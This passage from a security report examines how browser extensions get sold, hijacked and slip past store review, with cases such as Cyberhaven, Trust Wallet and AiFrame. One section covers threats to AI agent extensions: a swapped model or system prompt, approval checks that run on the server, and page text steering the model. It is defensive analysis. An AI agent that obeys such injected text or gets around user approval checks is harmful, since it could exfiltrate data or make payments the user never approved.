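Koi linked the extensions through similarities in their code and servers, and concluded that the group had been patient from the start. That may be right, but a developer who ran out of money after five years, or quietly sold the account, could leave much the same evidence. Koi also sells software that monitors extensions after installation, so it benefits if people see patient attackers as the main danger. Google and Microsoft told news outlets the extensions were no longer in their stores, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025).

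AI tools have also received updates of this kind. In *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 5,551 extensions with AI-related names or descriptions, all released between January and mid-September 2025. They found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions. One tactic they described was to publish a harmless version first and add the malicious behavior later. The rush of new releases also suggests a growing supply of small AI extensions that a buyer could try to acquire.

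### Do existing permissions limit a hijacker?

Google advises developers to request as few permissions as possible, partly because this limits what an attacker can reach "if the extension is compromised" (Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*). The argument is sound for a narrow extension. If an extension can only change the appearance of one video site, someone who hijacks it gets access to that site alone. To reach the user's bank, the attacker would have to request another host permission, which triggers a prompt.

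Attackers have good reason to avoid that prompt. It warns users that something has changed, and it can shrink the audience the attackers have just acquired, as Maddock's honest request did. Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, so people who rely on it are under some pressure to agree. Firefox keeps the previous version working if the user refuses, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*. That seems the better design, because users can refuse without losing the extension.

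QuickLens shows how uncertain this protection can be. SC Media reported that its malicious update added permissions. HEAL Security's *Pixel Perfect Extension Abuse Enables Covert Script Injection and Security Header Removal* described the update as silent in one place but said elsewhere that most users saw an ordinary permission prompt. Chrome would have shown a prompt only if the added permissions produced a new warning. If it did, either enough users accepted to make the attack worthwhile, or the attacker was willing to lose those who declined.

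A permission granted for an extension's original job can also be used for a different one. John Tuckner, founder of the extension security company Secure Annex, tested this by buying an extension called Website Blocker for $50 and paying another $5 to transfer it. He then submitted an update, which users began receiving hours later. The extension already had permission to block and redirect web requests, and Tuckner used it to send visitors from one address to a Rick Astley music video. He told CyberScoop, in *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises*, that an attacker could use the same permission to send people from a company's login page to a fake one.

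The attacker who targeted Trust Wallet's users wanted their wallet secrets. The extension itself handled those secrets, so restricting its access to other websites wouldn't have protected them. Password managers and any other extensions that store something valuable are exposed in the same way.

The limit offers little protection when an extension already has broad access. Gautam and colleagues found thousands of Chrome extensions with enough permission to read passwords as the browser sends them to websites. Someone who hijacked one of these extensions could steal passwords without requesting more permissions.

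An agent extension with access to all sites is close to the worst case for a takeover. Claude in Chrome, for example, already has so many permissions that a hijacker would have little left to request. Any site restrictions the user had set for the extension in Chrome's settings would still hold, because the browser enforces them. The agent's own approval prompts are less dependable. If the extension's code displays and enforces them, a malicious update can remove them.

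### Safeguards for developers and updates

Two-step login protects a developer whose password has been stolen, but it wouldn't have prevented either of the account attacks above. Cyberhaven's employee had it turned on but didn't have to use it when approving the attacker's application, and Trust Wallet's attacker used a key that worked without a login.

Cyberhaven's fixes addressed this gap more directly. Employees can no longer approve outside applications without a security review. The company also removed developers' permanent access to the store, leaving an emergency account that the security team controls, and set up notifications to that team for every new release.

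Cyberhaven also complained in January 2025 that the Chrome Web Store didn't let it sign its own extension. A digital signature lets the store check that an upload came from someone who holds a particular private key. Google already signed every Chrome extension automatically, so its signature proved only that the package had come through the store. In May 2025 Google added an option for developers to sign with their own key. They keep the private key and give the store the matching public key for checking signatures. The store rejects any upload without the right signature, according to Google's *What's happening in Chrome Extensions, June 2025* (2025). Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that this is meant to protect an extension even if an attacker gets into the developer's account or publishing system.

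This probably would have stopped the attack on Cyberhaven, if the attacker couldn't also turn the option off. For Trust Wallet, it would have depended on where the company kept the private key. If the key had been among the secrets exposed on GitHub, the attacker could have signed the malicious version too. The option had been available for seven months by then, but Trust Wallet's account mentions only a stolen publishing key, which suggests the company hadn't turned it on.

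Signed uploads are voluntary and protect only the Chrome version, so a developer who also publishes for Firefox or Edge has to secure those accounts separately. Signatures also can't stop a malicious owner. A seller can hand over the private key along with the extension, and ShadyPanda could have signed its own updates.

Telling users about a new owner would address the problem of extensions being sold. The warning Schneier quoted in 2014 still seems to apply to Chrome. Tuckner told CyberScoop that it was "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension had changed hands. The QuickLens store page showed a new contact address, but users would have noticed the change only if they had visited the page and remembered the old address.

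A notice alone might not achieve much, since few people could tell a good buyer from a bad one. Browsers could also pause updates until the user accepts the new owner, much as they do when an update triggers a new permission warning. Honest buyers would then lose some of the users they had paid for. This would make extensions harder to sell, but it would also reduce the incentive to buy them for abuse. Dishonest buyers could still try to avoid the notice. McConnell pointed out that a developer can sell the store account itself without transferring the listing.

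Delaying updates would give someone time to find a malicious version before it reached everyone. Cyberhaven detected its bad release about 22 hours after the code became active, so a two-day delay could have protected nearly all its users if the company had noticed just as quickly. But the Trust Wallet attack was discovered through stolen funds, and users can't report thefts by an update they haven't received. Releasing an update to a small share of users first would still allow such reports, but those users could lose money.

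The store or the user would have to control the delay, because anyone who steals the publisher's account can skip a delay that the publisher can skip. Cyberhaven planned to distribute its extension itself, release updates gradually and let customers decide how quickly to install them. This approach could suit a company's managed computers better than a home user's browser.

Delaying updates by a few days wouldn't have helped much with The Great Suspender, which stayed in Chrome for four months after its malicious release, or with Clean Master, which was malicious for more than a year before Koi's report. Delays also hold up fixes, and Trust Wallet needed its clean version to reach users as fast as possible. But if urgent fixes were exempt from the delay, attackers could label their own updates urgent.

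### Changing an agent without an update

These safeguards all concern the package that the user installs. An agent extension can also turn hostile while that package stays exactly the same.

The model that chooses the agent's actions runs on a server, and the company typically gives it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that apply to every user request. Someone who replaces the model, rewrites the system prompt or takes control of the server can change what the agent does in every user's browser. The extension itself doesn't change, so its version number stays the same, Chrome doesn't ask users to approve new permissions, and the store has no new package to review.

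None of the takeovers described above used this route, so its likelihood is hard to judge. But attackers have repeatedly tried to get something similar from conventional extensions. ShadyPanda's extensions fetched instructions every hour and QuickLens did so every five minutes, so their operators could change the attack without publishing another update. The operators had to build in a way to run outside code, which researchers could find and Manifest V3 forbids. An agent extension already takes instructions from a server as part of its normal work.

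A hostile extension is harder to spot when it is presented as an AI agent. The Hacker News reported that Palo Alto Networks had found an extension called Chrome MCP Server - AI Browser Control, which posed as an AI automation tool but gave its operator remote control of the browser. It seems to have been malicious by design rather than hijacked, but a hijacked agent would have the same disguise.

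Researchers would also have trouble collecting evidence, because they can download two versions of an extension and compare the code but usually can't inspect a company's server. The Great Suspender's operators hid their script by sending a harmless copy to people who requested it directly. An attacker who controlled an agent's server could similarly give most users normal answers while targeting the employees of one company.

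The installed package sets some limits on what a changed model can do. The model can use only the tools that the extension provides, and if the extension itself requires the user's approval before a payment, a new system prompt can't remove that step. A new prompt can remove it if the server decides when approval is necessary. Checks that run in the browser are therefore safer against changes to the model or its prompt than checks that run beside the model, although a malicious update to the extension could defeat them.

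An honest company can also cause trouble this way if it replaces a model to make the agent faster or more capable. The new model may be easier for a web page to mislead or more likely to act without confirmation. Built-in agents that rely on a remote model have the same weakness.

Companies could borrow some protections from software publishing, such as requiring a second employee to approve changes to the model or system prompt, keeping a record of changes that nobody can secretly edit, and testing each change on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. Publishing the dates of these changes would help employers work out whether an agent's odd behavior began with one of them. But users would still depend on the company to report its changes accurately, and someone who had taken over its systems might be able to falsify the reports.

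## Why store review misses malicious extensions

The malicious versions of Cyberhaven's and Trust Wallet's extensions both passed store review. Reviewers can check the permissions an extension requests, read the code in its package and run it to see what it does. These checks cover one version at one moment, and attackers have found ways around each of them.

According to Google's *Program Policies*, the store's rules guide these reviews and cover the whole user experience, including marketing and the web pages an extension leads to. Google announced in June 2025 that developers can give reviewers a test account for features behind a login or paywall.

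### Permissions, code and test runs

Permissions are the easiest part of an extension to check, but broad access is a weak sign of malice. *It's not Easy* (Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues, 2025) compared thousands of extensions that Google had removed as malware with others that had stayed in the store. The most common host permissions among the harmless extensions covered all sites. The ten most common among the malicious ones were all for Google addresses, mostly its search pages in different countries. A reviewer who concentrated on extensions with access to all sites would mostly be checking extensions from honest developers.

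Reading the code can reveal problems that even the developer has missed. In *Featured Badge Removed* (2025), Vess, the maker of PrintFriendly, described how the store rejected an update because newly added PDF software called a remote script. PrintFriendly had been in the store since 2011, and Vess wrote that his team hadn't known about the script.

A malicious extension can start with a harmless version, which gives reviewers nothing to find. Seetharam and colleagues traced the versions of an extension that imitated the AI service DeepSeek and found the first two clean. A later version added the address of the operator's server and scrambled the 8,000-line background script again, so almost all of it differed from the previous version. The store could still have caught the update, but a reviewer would have had to find the important change among thousands of meaningless ones.

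Scrambled code is often easier to understand by running it than by reading it. *Hulk* (2014) describes an early system that ran 48,000 Chrome extensions to test them. It showed each extension web pages that adapted to what the extension looked for, and simulated browser events that might trigger hidden behavior. Such a test can still end before a delayed attack begins. An operator can also delay the attack until a server sends a signal, or hide it from anyone who seems to be investigating, as ShadyPanda did.

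When the store removes an extension, its operator can submit it again under another name. For *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador collected 366,617 extensions from the Chrome Web Store over four years, along with Google's reasons for removals. They found 17,021 listed extensions that behaved almost exactly like removed ones. Most violations in their data were minor. Wallpaper extensions that change the new-tab page made up 83% of the extensions in the largest groups of copies. Even so, a store that has removed an extension should be able to recognize a near-identical copy. About 11% of the rule-breaking extensions still listed came from publishers with earlier removals.

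*Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) found that malicious extensions change their names and their developers' names more often than other extensions do. It also found 104 extensions that returned to the Chrome store under the same listing after Google removed them for malware. Some of these may have been honest extensions that Google removed by mistake or that their developers fixed. Another 11 extensions stayed in Edge's store after Google removed the Chrome versions as malware, so removal from one store doesn't reliably lead to removal from the other.

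Some operators publish so many copies of their extensions that losing a few hardly matters. Belfiore (2026), in *Plus de 700 faux VPN*, reported that Socket had found 737 Chrome extensions posing as free VPNs or similar services, from at least 40 developer accounts. In October 2026, researchers described 319 extensions, installed 13.4 million times in total, that sent people's searches through the operators' servers (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*).

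Google made this harder in August 2026, when it set a default limit of two published extensions per developer account. At that limit, the 737 VPN extensions would have needed about 370 accounts. But Bay said that existing extensions could stay, that the limit varies with a publisher's record, and that most requests for a higher limit get an immediate answer. The effect will depend on how often Google approves those requests.

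### AiFrame

The AiFrame campaign, which LayerX reported in February 2026, combined most of these methods and supplied much of its behavior from a server. Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions with more than 260,000 users, although its own list has 32. Many posed as assistants from AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The extensions had different names but shared the same code, permissions and servers.

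The extensions covered the user's current page with a frame, which is an area of a web page that displays another page. The frame looked like part of the extension, but its contents came from the operators' server. When this remote page sent a request, the installed package could extract the readable text of the open tab or, if the browser allowed it, start speech recognition and produce a transcript. The package then returned the results to the remote page.

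The operators could therefore change what users saw, and when the extension read their pages, by editing a website, which gave the store no new package to review. Manifest V3 bans remote code, but the remote page ran as an ordinary web page inside its frame, and all the extension code that responded to it was in the package. The design seems to have avoided the ban while leaving in place the danger it was meant to address.

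Fifteen of the extensions also had a script that read email in Gmail, sometimes including drafts. When a user asked for a summary or a suggested reply, the extension sent the text to the operators' servers. An honest email assistant with a remote model does much the same, and Kahllon doesn't document what the operators did with the messages. The stronger evidence of bad intent is that the operators impersonated other companies, published the same extension under dozens of names and ran a company website where nothing worked.

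Removing one of the extensions had little effect. Google took down Gemini AI Sidebar, which had 80,000 installations, on February 6, 2025. Two weeks later, the operators published an identical extension called AI Sidebar, which gained 50,000 installations. The campaign's total includes both figures, so it may count some people twice.

LayerX's report didn't end the campaign either. *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026), by the internet security company DomainTools, found seven extensions promoted on a website linked to the same operators. One of them had appeared on LayerX's list as Google Gemini. It was still in the store in April, but the operators had renamed it AI Agent and were advertising it as an autonomous agent that could complete tasks in the browser.

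Another extension was an authenticator, which generates login codes. It requested access to all sites, but its code never used that access. DomainTools concluded that the operators had prepared it for a malicious update, which could then arrive without a new permission prompt. Developers sometimes request unnecessary permissions through carelessness, but the link to AiFrame makes it likely that these operators planned a malicious update. A reviewer could have compared the manifest with the code and questioned the mismatch before any such update existed.

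Two other extensions from the group were already active. One exported AI chats to PDF as advertised but also loaded an invisible frame from the operators' server, which they could use to demand payment for Google's free Gemini service. The other converted images and connected to an original AiFrame server that was still running.

### Counting what gets through

A store can catch nearly all malicious extensions and still expose a very large number of people to the rest. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), Google's account of its own work, describes a system that found 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of everything developers had submitted to the store. The paper reports a detection rate of 96.5% and says Google removed half of the malicious extensions within 25 minutes of their creation. Yet fewer than 100 that escaped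 immediate detection infected more than 50 million Chrome users.

Google's removal labels allow a more recent estimate. Of the extensions that Moreno and colleagues collected between 2020 and 2024, Google had labeled 5,647 as malware, or about 1.5%. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 10% because it leaves out everything the store rejected before publication. It also leaves out malware Google hadn't found. The labels are inconsistent too, since Google classed some wallpaper extensions as malware and nearly identical ones as minor policy violations.

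Seetharam and colleagues searched for malicious AI-themed extensions that had already reached the store. They looked for warning signs in each extension's code, its behavior when running, the servers it contacted and its developer's history. They then reviewed the candidates by hand and confirmed 154 new cases, 2.8% of the 5,551 extensions they examined.

The true share is unknown. The researchers didn't measure how many malicious extensions their method missed, and they work for a company that sells security products. Some cases also depend on how one defines malicious. The researchers counted Supersonic AI, an email assistant with 26 users, because it sent the text of opened emails to an outside server. In one test, that text included a LinkedIn verification code. But the extension advertised email summaries, and it sent the text to produce one. The practice is risky, and the researchers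 suspected that the extension's five-star reviews were fake, but the data transfer alone doesn't show intent to steal.

The 154 cases are also an imprecise measure of an "AI" problem. One extension found during this search offered custom Pokémon cursors and led users toward unwanted software.

### Why automated detectors get worse

Automated detection is attractive because a program can check an extension in seconds. Rosenzweig and colleagues built three detectors and tested them using 7,140 extensions that Google had labeled as malware and 63,598 that they assumed were harmless because these had stayed in the store. One detector examined the code, another used details such as permissions, file counts and the store description, and the third combined both.

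The combined detector correctly classified 98% of the extensions set aside at random for testing, catching 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 1.3% of the harmless ones. But a random split mixes old and new extensions, so the detector had already been trained on examples of the latest tricks. When the researchers retrained the detectors without any malicious extensions from 2023 and tested them on those extensions, the detectors missed between 54% and 79%. The detector that relied on code alone missed the most.

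The detectors had learned signs of malice that went out of date, a problem researchers call concept drift. Malicious extensions in the data typically contained 141 files, compared with 16 for harmless ones, and many were wallpaper extensions. Such signs disappear when operators change their products or how they package them. Harmless extensions change too, and some start to look like older malware.

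The problem was especially clear when Manifest V3 arrived. A detector trained on extensions from before 2021 caught only 16% of the malicious Manifest V3 extensions released in 2021. The following year, after training on a few examples, it caught 45%.

The researchers also ran their detectors on 35,462 store extensions from 2023 without knowing which were malicious. All three detectors flagged 1,131 of them. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and confirmed that 40 were malicious, with 11 million users in total. Google had already removed another 28 of the 1,131 as malware. So the detectors found serious cases that review had missed, but most of the extensions checked by hand were not clearly malicious. By September 2025, Google had removed 17 of the 40, developers had updated another 17, and six remained unchanged.

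Each month, the researchers retrained the detector with correct labels for the 15 extensions it had classified with the least confidence. This reduced its errors, and using 50 extensions brought no substantial further gain. The detector still performed poorly in some months, when new extensions differed too much from earlier ones.

General antivirus tools did much worse. VirusTotal runs a file through more than 70 security products, but only 293 of the 7,140 known malicious extensions triggered a warning from any of them.

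DomainTools argued that current AI should be more than adequate to identify extensions like AiFrame's. That seems right for the authenticator, since an AI model that can read code could notice an unused permission without having seen a similar attack before. Rosenzweig and colleagues didn't test language models in this role, and they expect any automated detector to need constant updating. A reviewer who reads code better also still couldn't know what a remote server will send after the review.

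### The cost of false alarms

Even a very good detector makes many mistakes when most extensions are harmless. Suppose exactly 154 of the 5,551 AI-themed extensions are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would catch about 146 malicious extensions, miss about 8, and wrongly flag about 108 of the 5,397 harmless ones.

That makes 254 flagged extensions, of which only about 57% are malicious. The true share of all extensions that are malicious is unknown, so the table also shows results for 1% and 10%.

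| Share that is malicious | Caught | Missed | Harmless but flagged | Flagged extensions that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53 | 3 | 110 | About 32% |
| 2.8% (154 extensions) | 146 | 8 | 108 | About 57% |
| 10% | 527 | 28 | 100 | About 84% |

The Chrome store had nearly 200,000 extensions in December 2025, according to Chaudhry and colleagues. If almost all are harmless, a review with a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag nearly 4,000 of them, and their later updates could trigger more false alarms. Someone has to examine these cases, or honest developers will have their work delayed or rejected.

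A store can set its detector to require stronger evidence before flagging an extension. In the laboratory test by Rosenzweig and colleagues, a stricter setting cut false alarms from about 1% to 0.05%, while the share of malicious extensions caught fell from about 96% to 91%. That trade-off seems good for extensions with few users, but a missed extension could have millions, so a store would do better to apply the stricter setting to the small ones and examine popular ones more closely.

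Reviewers are also handling more submissions. In *What's new in web extensions*, Mihajlija (2026) reported that monthly developer registrations had more than doubled in a year, partly because AI makes extensions easier to write. Bay acknowledged in August 2026 that the volume had lengthened review times, but said Google had since brought them back to normal.

### Badges and ratings

Users who can't inspect an extension may rely on its "Featured" badge. Google's *Find great extensions with new Chrome Web Store badges* says that Chrome staff manually evaluate each extension before awarding the badge, which recognizes good technical practice, user experience and design. Google's *Discovery on the Chrome Web Store* calls badges "an added signal of quality and trust" and says they may improve an extension's position in search results.

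Urban VPN Proxy and QuickLens both had the badge, as did several AiFrame extensions and the later authenticator. These cases show that a manual evaluation can miss abuse or become outdated, and that the badge can then help a bad extension find more users. Nobody has compared rates of abuse in badged and unbadged extensions, so the cases don't show that badged ones are more dangerous.

Google announced in August 2026 that it would end the badge later that year. Bay said stricter standards for all extensions had made it less meaningful, and he encouraged developers to treat ratings as the strongest sign of quality. Ratings now give more weight to recent reviews, which should help if users notice that an update has made an extension worse.

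Users often don't notice malicious behavior, because an extension that copies chats in the background can still block ads or change wallpaper. In Rosenzweig and colleagues' training data, "good" and "love" were the two most common keywords in reviews of malicious extensions. Complaints that something did "not work" ranked among the top ten only for harmless extensions. Vargas (2026) pointed out in *Chrome wants more extension reviews, but good ratings won’t keep malware out* that strong ratings can hide malicious behavior that arrives in a later update. Operators can also post fake reviews.

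### The July 2026 rules

Google tightened its rules on data collection in July 2026 and began enforcing them on August 1. An extension may now collect only data that is strictly necessary for its disclosed purpose (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Developers must prominently disclose all data collection, even when it is closely related to that purpose, and must tell users if their practices change after installation.

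These rules would give Google clear grounds to remove an extension like Urban VPN Proxy, because a VPN doesn't need copies of people's chatbot conversations. Reviewers can compare an extension's stated purpose with its code and the data it sends during a test. But they can't follow the data after it reaches the developer's server, so they have to trust the developer about whether it is kept or sold.

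The announcement also bans extensions designed to get around the safety measures of AI services, but none of the announced changes limits what an agent extension may do on a web page.

### Reviewing an agent extension

Mihajlija reported that, by Google's figures, 17% of the extensions created for the store in the previous year used AI, which suggests that reviewers now see AI features often. Most of these extensions may be simple chat or writing tools rather than agents.

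Reviewers of an agent extension can check whether the listing comes from the company it names and whether the permissions suit its purpose. They can read the code to see which tools the model can use, which servers the extension contacts, and whether the package itself requires approval before a risky action. They can watch the agent carry out some tasks with a test account.

Reviewers' tests of an AI agent can uncover bad behavior but can't rule it out, because the model may act differently after the company changes it or on a page the reviewers didn't try.

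Reviewers can't always distinguish an honest agent from something like AiFrame by its code. In both, the package can read pages, and a remote system controls when it does. Kahllon recommends treating extensions that hand their core functions to changeable remote systems as potential surveillance platforms. This is reasonable for a chat sidebar from an unknown publisher, but applied strictly, it would also cover Claude in Chrome and any other agent extension that relies on a remote model.

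Reviewers could ask developers to put more of an agent's limits in the package, where reviewers can read and test them. They cannot verify a promise that the model will always get the user's approval before making a payment.

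## How browsers have redesigned extension permissions

Store review is meant to keep malicious extensions out, and permissions are meant to limit the damage from those that get in and from legitimate extensions with security flaws. Since 2009, browser makers have redesigned permissions several times, mostly on the assumption that an extension can do its job with less access than it would otherwise get. That's true of many conventional extensions, but much less so of an agent that works on whatever site its user chooses.

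### Honest extensions with flaws

Chrome's original permission system was designed more to protect well-meant extensions from attack than to stop malicious ones. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (2010), Barth, Felt and colleagues assumed that the developer was honest but made mistakes, and that the attacker ran a web page the user visited. At the time, a Firefox extension could do anything on the computer that the user could, including reading files and starting other programs. A page that exploited a bug in an extension could get the same rights.

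The researchers examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than the full set of privileges. But 76% used browser functions more powerful than their task required. For example, an extension that only needs to save its settings might use a function that can write to any file. Firefox couldn't remove the powerful functions without breaking these extensions, so the researchers proposed a new system.

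This design follows the principle of least privilege. The developer declares in advance what the extension needs, and the browser grants nothing more. The design also separates content scripts from a more powerful core, the forerunner of today's background code, and isolates the scripts' variables from the page's. The few extensions that need it can have a third part, a program that runs outside the browser. A hostile page would have to take over the content script and then trick the core, and even then it would gain only the powers the developer had declared.

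Google adopted this design for Chrome. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) tested how well it worked by reviewing 100 Chrome extensions, and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Felt had helped to design the system, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent, but its results were unfavorable.

The isolation mostly stopped web pages from attacking extensions directly. Many of the remaining problems came from extensions loading scripts over unencrypted connections, which let someone on the same network replace the scripts. Others arose when an extension carelessly copied information about a page, such as its title, into one of its own pages, where the browser could run part of it as code. The researchers calculated that banning both scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and scripts written directly into an extension's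 pages would have prevented 47 of the 50 most severe vulnerabilities. Chrome's second manifest version, introduced around the same time, included both restrictions.

An agent extension fits the original assumptions well, since its developer is usually honest and the danger often comes from a page. The isolation still protects the extension's code and variables, but it can't protect the model from the page's text. The model has to read that text to do its job, and its answers then direct the most powerful part of the extension. The ban on scripts in extension pages worked because a browser can distinguish code from ordinary text, but it has no similar way to distinguish text that informs a model from text intended to give it orders.

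Splitting the extension into parts can still help. The background code can treat each request from the model as untrusted, as it should already treat messages from a content script, and refuse any action the task couldn't need.

### Warnings at installation

Least privilege depends on developers requesting few permissions or on users refusing excessive requests. Install warnings are meant to let users refuse, but some are hard to interpret. According to Rijo, permission to control the browser's proxy settings, which determine where its traffic goes, produces the same warning as access to all sites. Permission to watch network requests produces no warning of its own.

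Some of the best evidence on whether people read such warnings comes from phones. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that 17% of participants in a laboratory study paid attention to permissions while installing an app. In a separate online survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android then, much like Chrome now, required users to accept the whole list of permissions to install an app. Chrome's warnings are shorter, so people may understand them better, but most users probably don't study them.

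People who read permission warnings carefully will often see the most alarming one, for access to all sites, on harmless software. That access was the most common host permission among the harmless extensions that Rosenzweig and colleagues studied. A person who refused every extension with that warning would give up most ad blockers and password managers, but someone who accepts it for those has little reason to refuse the next extension that shows it.

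Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* explains that an extension's ability to read passwords or emails is usually not a security bug, because extensions are supposed to have that access if the user has granted them the right permissions. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it means that a great deal depends on the user's decision at installation.

For an agent extension, the all-sites warning is accurate but leaves out most of what is new. "Read and change" technically covers sending an email or paying a bill, but a user who has seen the same words on an ad blocker probably won't expect that. The user also won't learn from the warning that a model on a server will see their pages, or that a stranger's text might influence what the agent does.

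### Choosing sites after installation

Chrome 70 let users narrow an extension's access without removing the extension. Google announced on the Chromium Blog in October 2018 that users would be able to restrict an extension to a list of sites or require a click before it could access the current page. By default, extensions could still access every site they requested.

Developers can choose narrower access themselves. The activeTab permission gives an extension temporary access to the current tab after the user clicks the extension. It produces no install warning, which gives developers a reason to prefer it. It suits a tool that saves a page as a PDF, but not an ad blocker, which has to work before the user does anything.

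Apple chose a stricter default for Safari, which has supported this type of extension since 2020. Safari asks about each website, and the user can allow access for a day or permanently. Firefox has become less strict. At first, its Manifest V3 extensions couldn't access the sites listed in their manifests until users granted permission themselves. Since Firefox 127, released in June 2024, the browser has asked for these permissions at installation, though users can still revoke them at any time. Rijo describes both browsers as stricter than Chrome, but for Firefox the difference is now fairly small.

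Google has also tried to make Chrome's controls easier to find. It showed designs for a new extensions menu in 2024 and began testing it with a small share of users of Canary, Chrome's experimental version. In *The new extensions menu is unwieldy due to overabundance of extraneous info*, a thread on the Chromium developers' forum, a user complained about the extra scrolling. A reply, apparently from the Chrome team, said that making site access more visible was intentional and that no default permissions were changing.

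These controls would have helped more in the earlier cases where the abuse strayed further from the extension's advertised job. If the extensions in the DataSpii leak had needed a click for access, they would have seen far fewer pages. A site list could have kept Urban VPN Proxy's scripts out of chatbot pages, which a VPN has no need to read. But the extensions that stole Workday sessions were advertised as tools for Workday, so a user who limited them to that site would still have lost the account.

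An agent extension can work within a site list if the user knows in advance which sites the task requires. Someone who wants an invoice total copied into an expense form could allow only the supplier's portal and the employer's expense site. Neither a misled model nor a hostile update could then use the extension's host permissions to read that person's mail. But if the same person asks the agent to find a cheap replacement for a broken printer, nobody knows beforehand which shops the agent will need to visit.

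Access on click restricts an agent even more. It works for summarizing the page on the screen, but a task that moves between tabs would need a click on each new site, and a scheduled task might run when nobody is at the computer to click.

The new menu offers a possible compromise. According to Google's *What's new*, a log of changes for extension developers, Google added a function that lets an extension ask for access to a site through the menu. An agent could ask only when it reached a site it needed, much as in the restricted sessions some people have proposed for agents. This would be slower than having access to every site, but the browser would keep the list of permitted sites and the model couldn't add to it.

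A user's site list may also fail to stop an agent that works through the debugger. The list controls host permissions, but the debugger permission is a separate grant that also lets an extension read and change pages.

### Manifest V3 and code from elsewhere

The controls added in 2018 limited where an extension could act. When Google announced them, it also signaled a new manifest version that would limit how extensions work. That version, Manifest V3, reached a test release of Chrome in December 2020. It introduced the ban on code from outside the package, replaced background pages that could stay open permanently with service workers that stop when idle, and changed how extensions block network requests.

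Chrome's transition away from Manifest V2 took nearly eight years from the first announcement. The Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions in January 2022, but the ordinary version of Chrome didn't begin disabling the old ones until October 2024. In July 2025, with Chrome 138, Google removed the setting for turning them back on, although a less obvious workaround still worked until June 2026. The store removed the remaining listings around August 31, 2026, according to *The Manifest V2 era on the Chrome Web Store is officially over* (Cubbins, 2026).

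In *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) converted 517 known malicious extensions to the new format to test how much malicious behavior would survive the change. Only 154, or about 30%, still worked. The new rules had removed nearly 88% of the browser functions associated with the extensions' malicious behavior.

That result applies only if attackers do not respond. When the researchers adapted the malicious code to the new rules, 290 of the extensions, or 56%, could do harm again. This figure is the better guide to Manifest V3's lasting effect, because criminals who make money from an extension have every reason to rewrite it. Even 56% may be too low, since the researchers were showing that adaptation was possible and did not need to get every extension working again. But rewriting takes time, and some attackers with low-value operations may not have bothered.

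Later attacks support the less optimistic reading. The wallet-draining extensions that Socket reported in August 2026 could still receive new modules from their operators' servers. The operators were breaking the rule about where code comes from, which works only if the store or the browser notices violations.

Chrome also makes an exception for user script managers, which run scripts that people find or write themselves and would not have survived a complete ban. The user must turn on a separate switch for each such extension. According to *Important Announcement*, a notice on the Chromium developers' forum, the switch is off by default for new installations. This is a sensible way to handle a dangerous permission that only some users need, because it requires a deliberate step separate from the install prompt.

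As AiFrame showed, the ban doesn't stop a server from directing what an extension does, but it does keep an agent's set of tools fixed. If the package has no tool for downloading files, the company has to submit an update to add one. This protection is strongest when each tool is narrow. The debugger permission can undermine it because, according to Google's documentation, it lets an extension monitor network traffic, debug a page's code and change the page's contents. If the package forwards any debugger command the server sends, the server can give the agent new abilities without an update. A safer package would accept only a short list of commands, such as clicking and scrolling. Reviewers could check that by reading the code.

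### The dispute over ad blockers

The most disputed part of Manifest V3 was the change to request blocking. Under Manifest V2, an ad blocker could receive each network request before the browser sent it and run its own code to decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, most extensions have to give Chrome a list of rules in advance. Chrome applies the rules itself, so the extension doesn't need to see the requests.

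Raymond Hill, the developer of the ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected in January 2019, when Google's plans became public. He argued that if such a list became the only way to block requests, uBlock Origin could no longer exist. A fixed set of rule types couldn't express everything his code did, and the proposed limit of 30,000 rules was too low for the lists that ad blockers already used.

Google defended the plan on the Chromium Blog in June 2019, mainly on privacy grounds. Under the old system, Chrome gave an extension the details of every request, which could include sensitive information, even if the extension only blocked a few ads. Google also reported that 42% of malicious extensions since January 2018 had used the function for intercepting requests. It promised to raise the limit to 150,000 rules, shared among a user's extensions.

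The 42% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it counts malicious extensions that used the function at all, while Manifest V3 removed only the power to block requests this way. Extensions can still watch them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this objection in *Google's Plans for Chrome Extensions Won't Really Help Security* (2019). Watching requests is most of what an extension needs to do to steal browsing data. The privacy argument is stronger for honest ad blockers, because one that relies only on rules can work without receiving the user's traffic, so a later owner would have less to abuse.

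Google loosened the limits. Chrome now guarantees each extension 30,000 rules in its package and has a shared pool that can raise the total to 330,000. An extension can add another 30,000 while running. In response to feedback, Google also added a way to match rules against information in a server's reply. Developers can skip store review for some updates that change only these rules. The store can allow this because a blocking rule has a limited, predictable effect, while the effects of new program code are much harder to limit or predict.

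*Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared ad blockers built for the two manifest versions and found no statistically significant reduction in how well the new ones blocked ads or trackers. Hill's prediction was right about his own extension in its original form, but the wider fear that ad blocking in Chrome would stop working seems to have been wrong. Average performance doesn't measure everything people valued in uBlock Origin, such as being able to write elaborate rules of their own.

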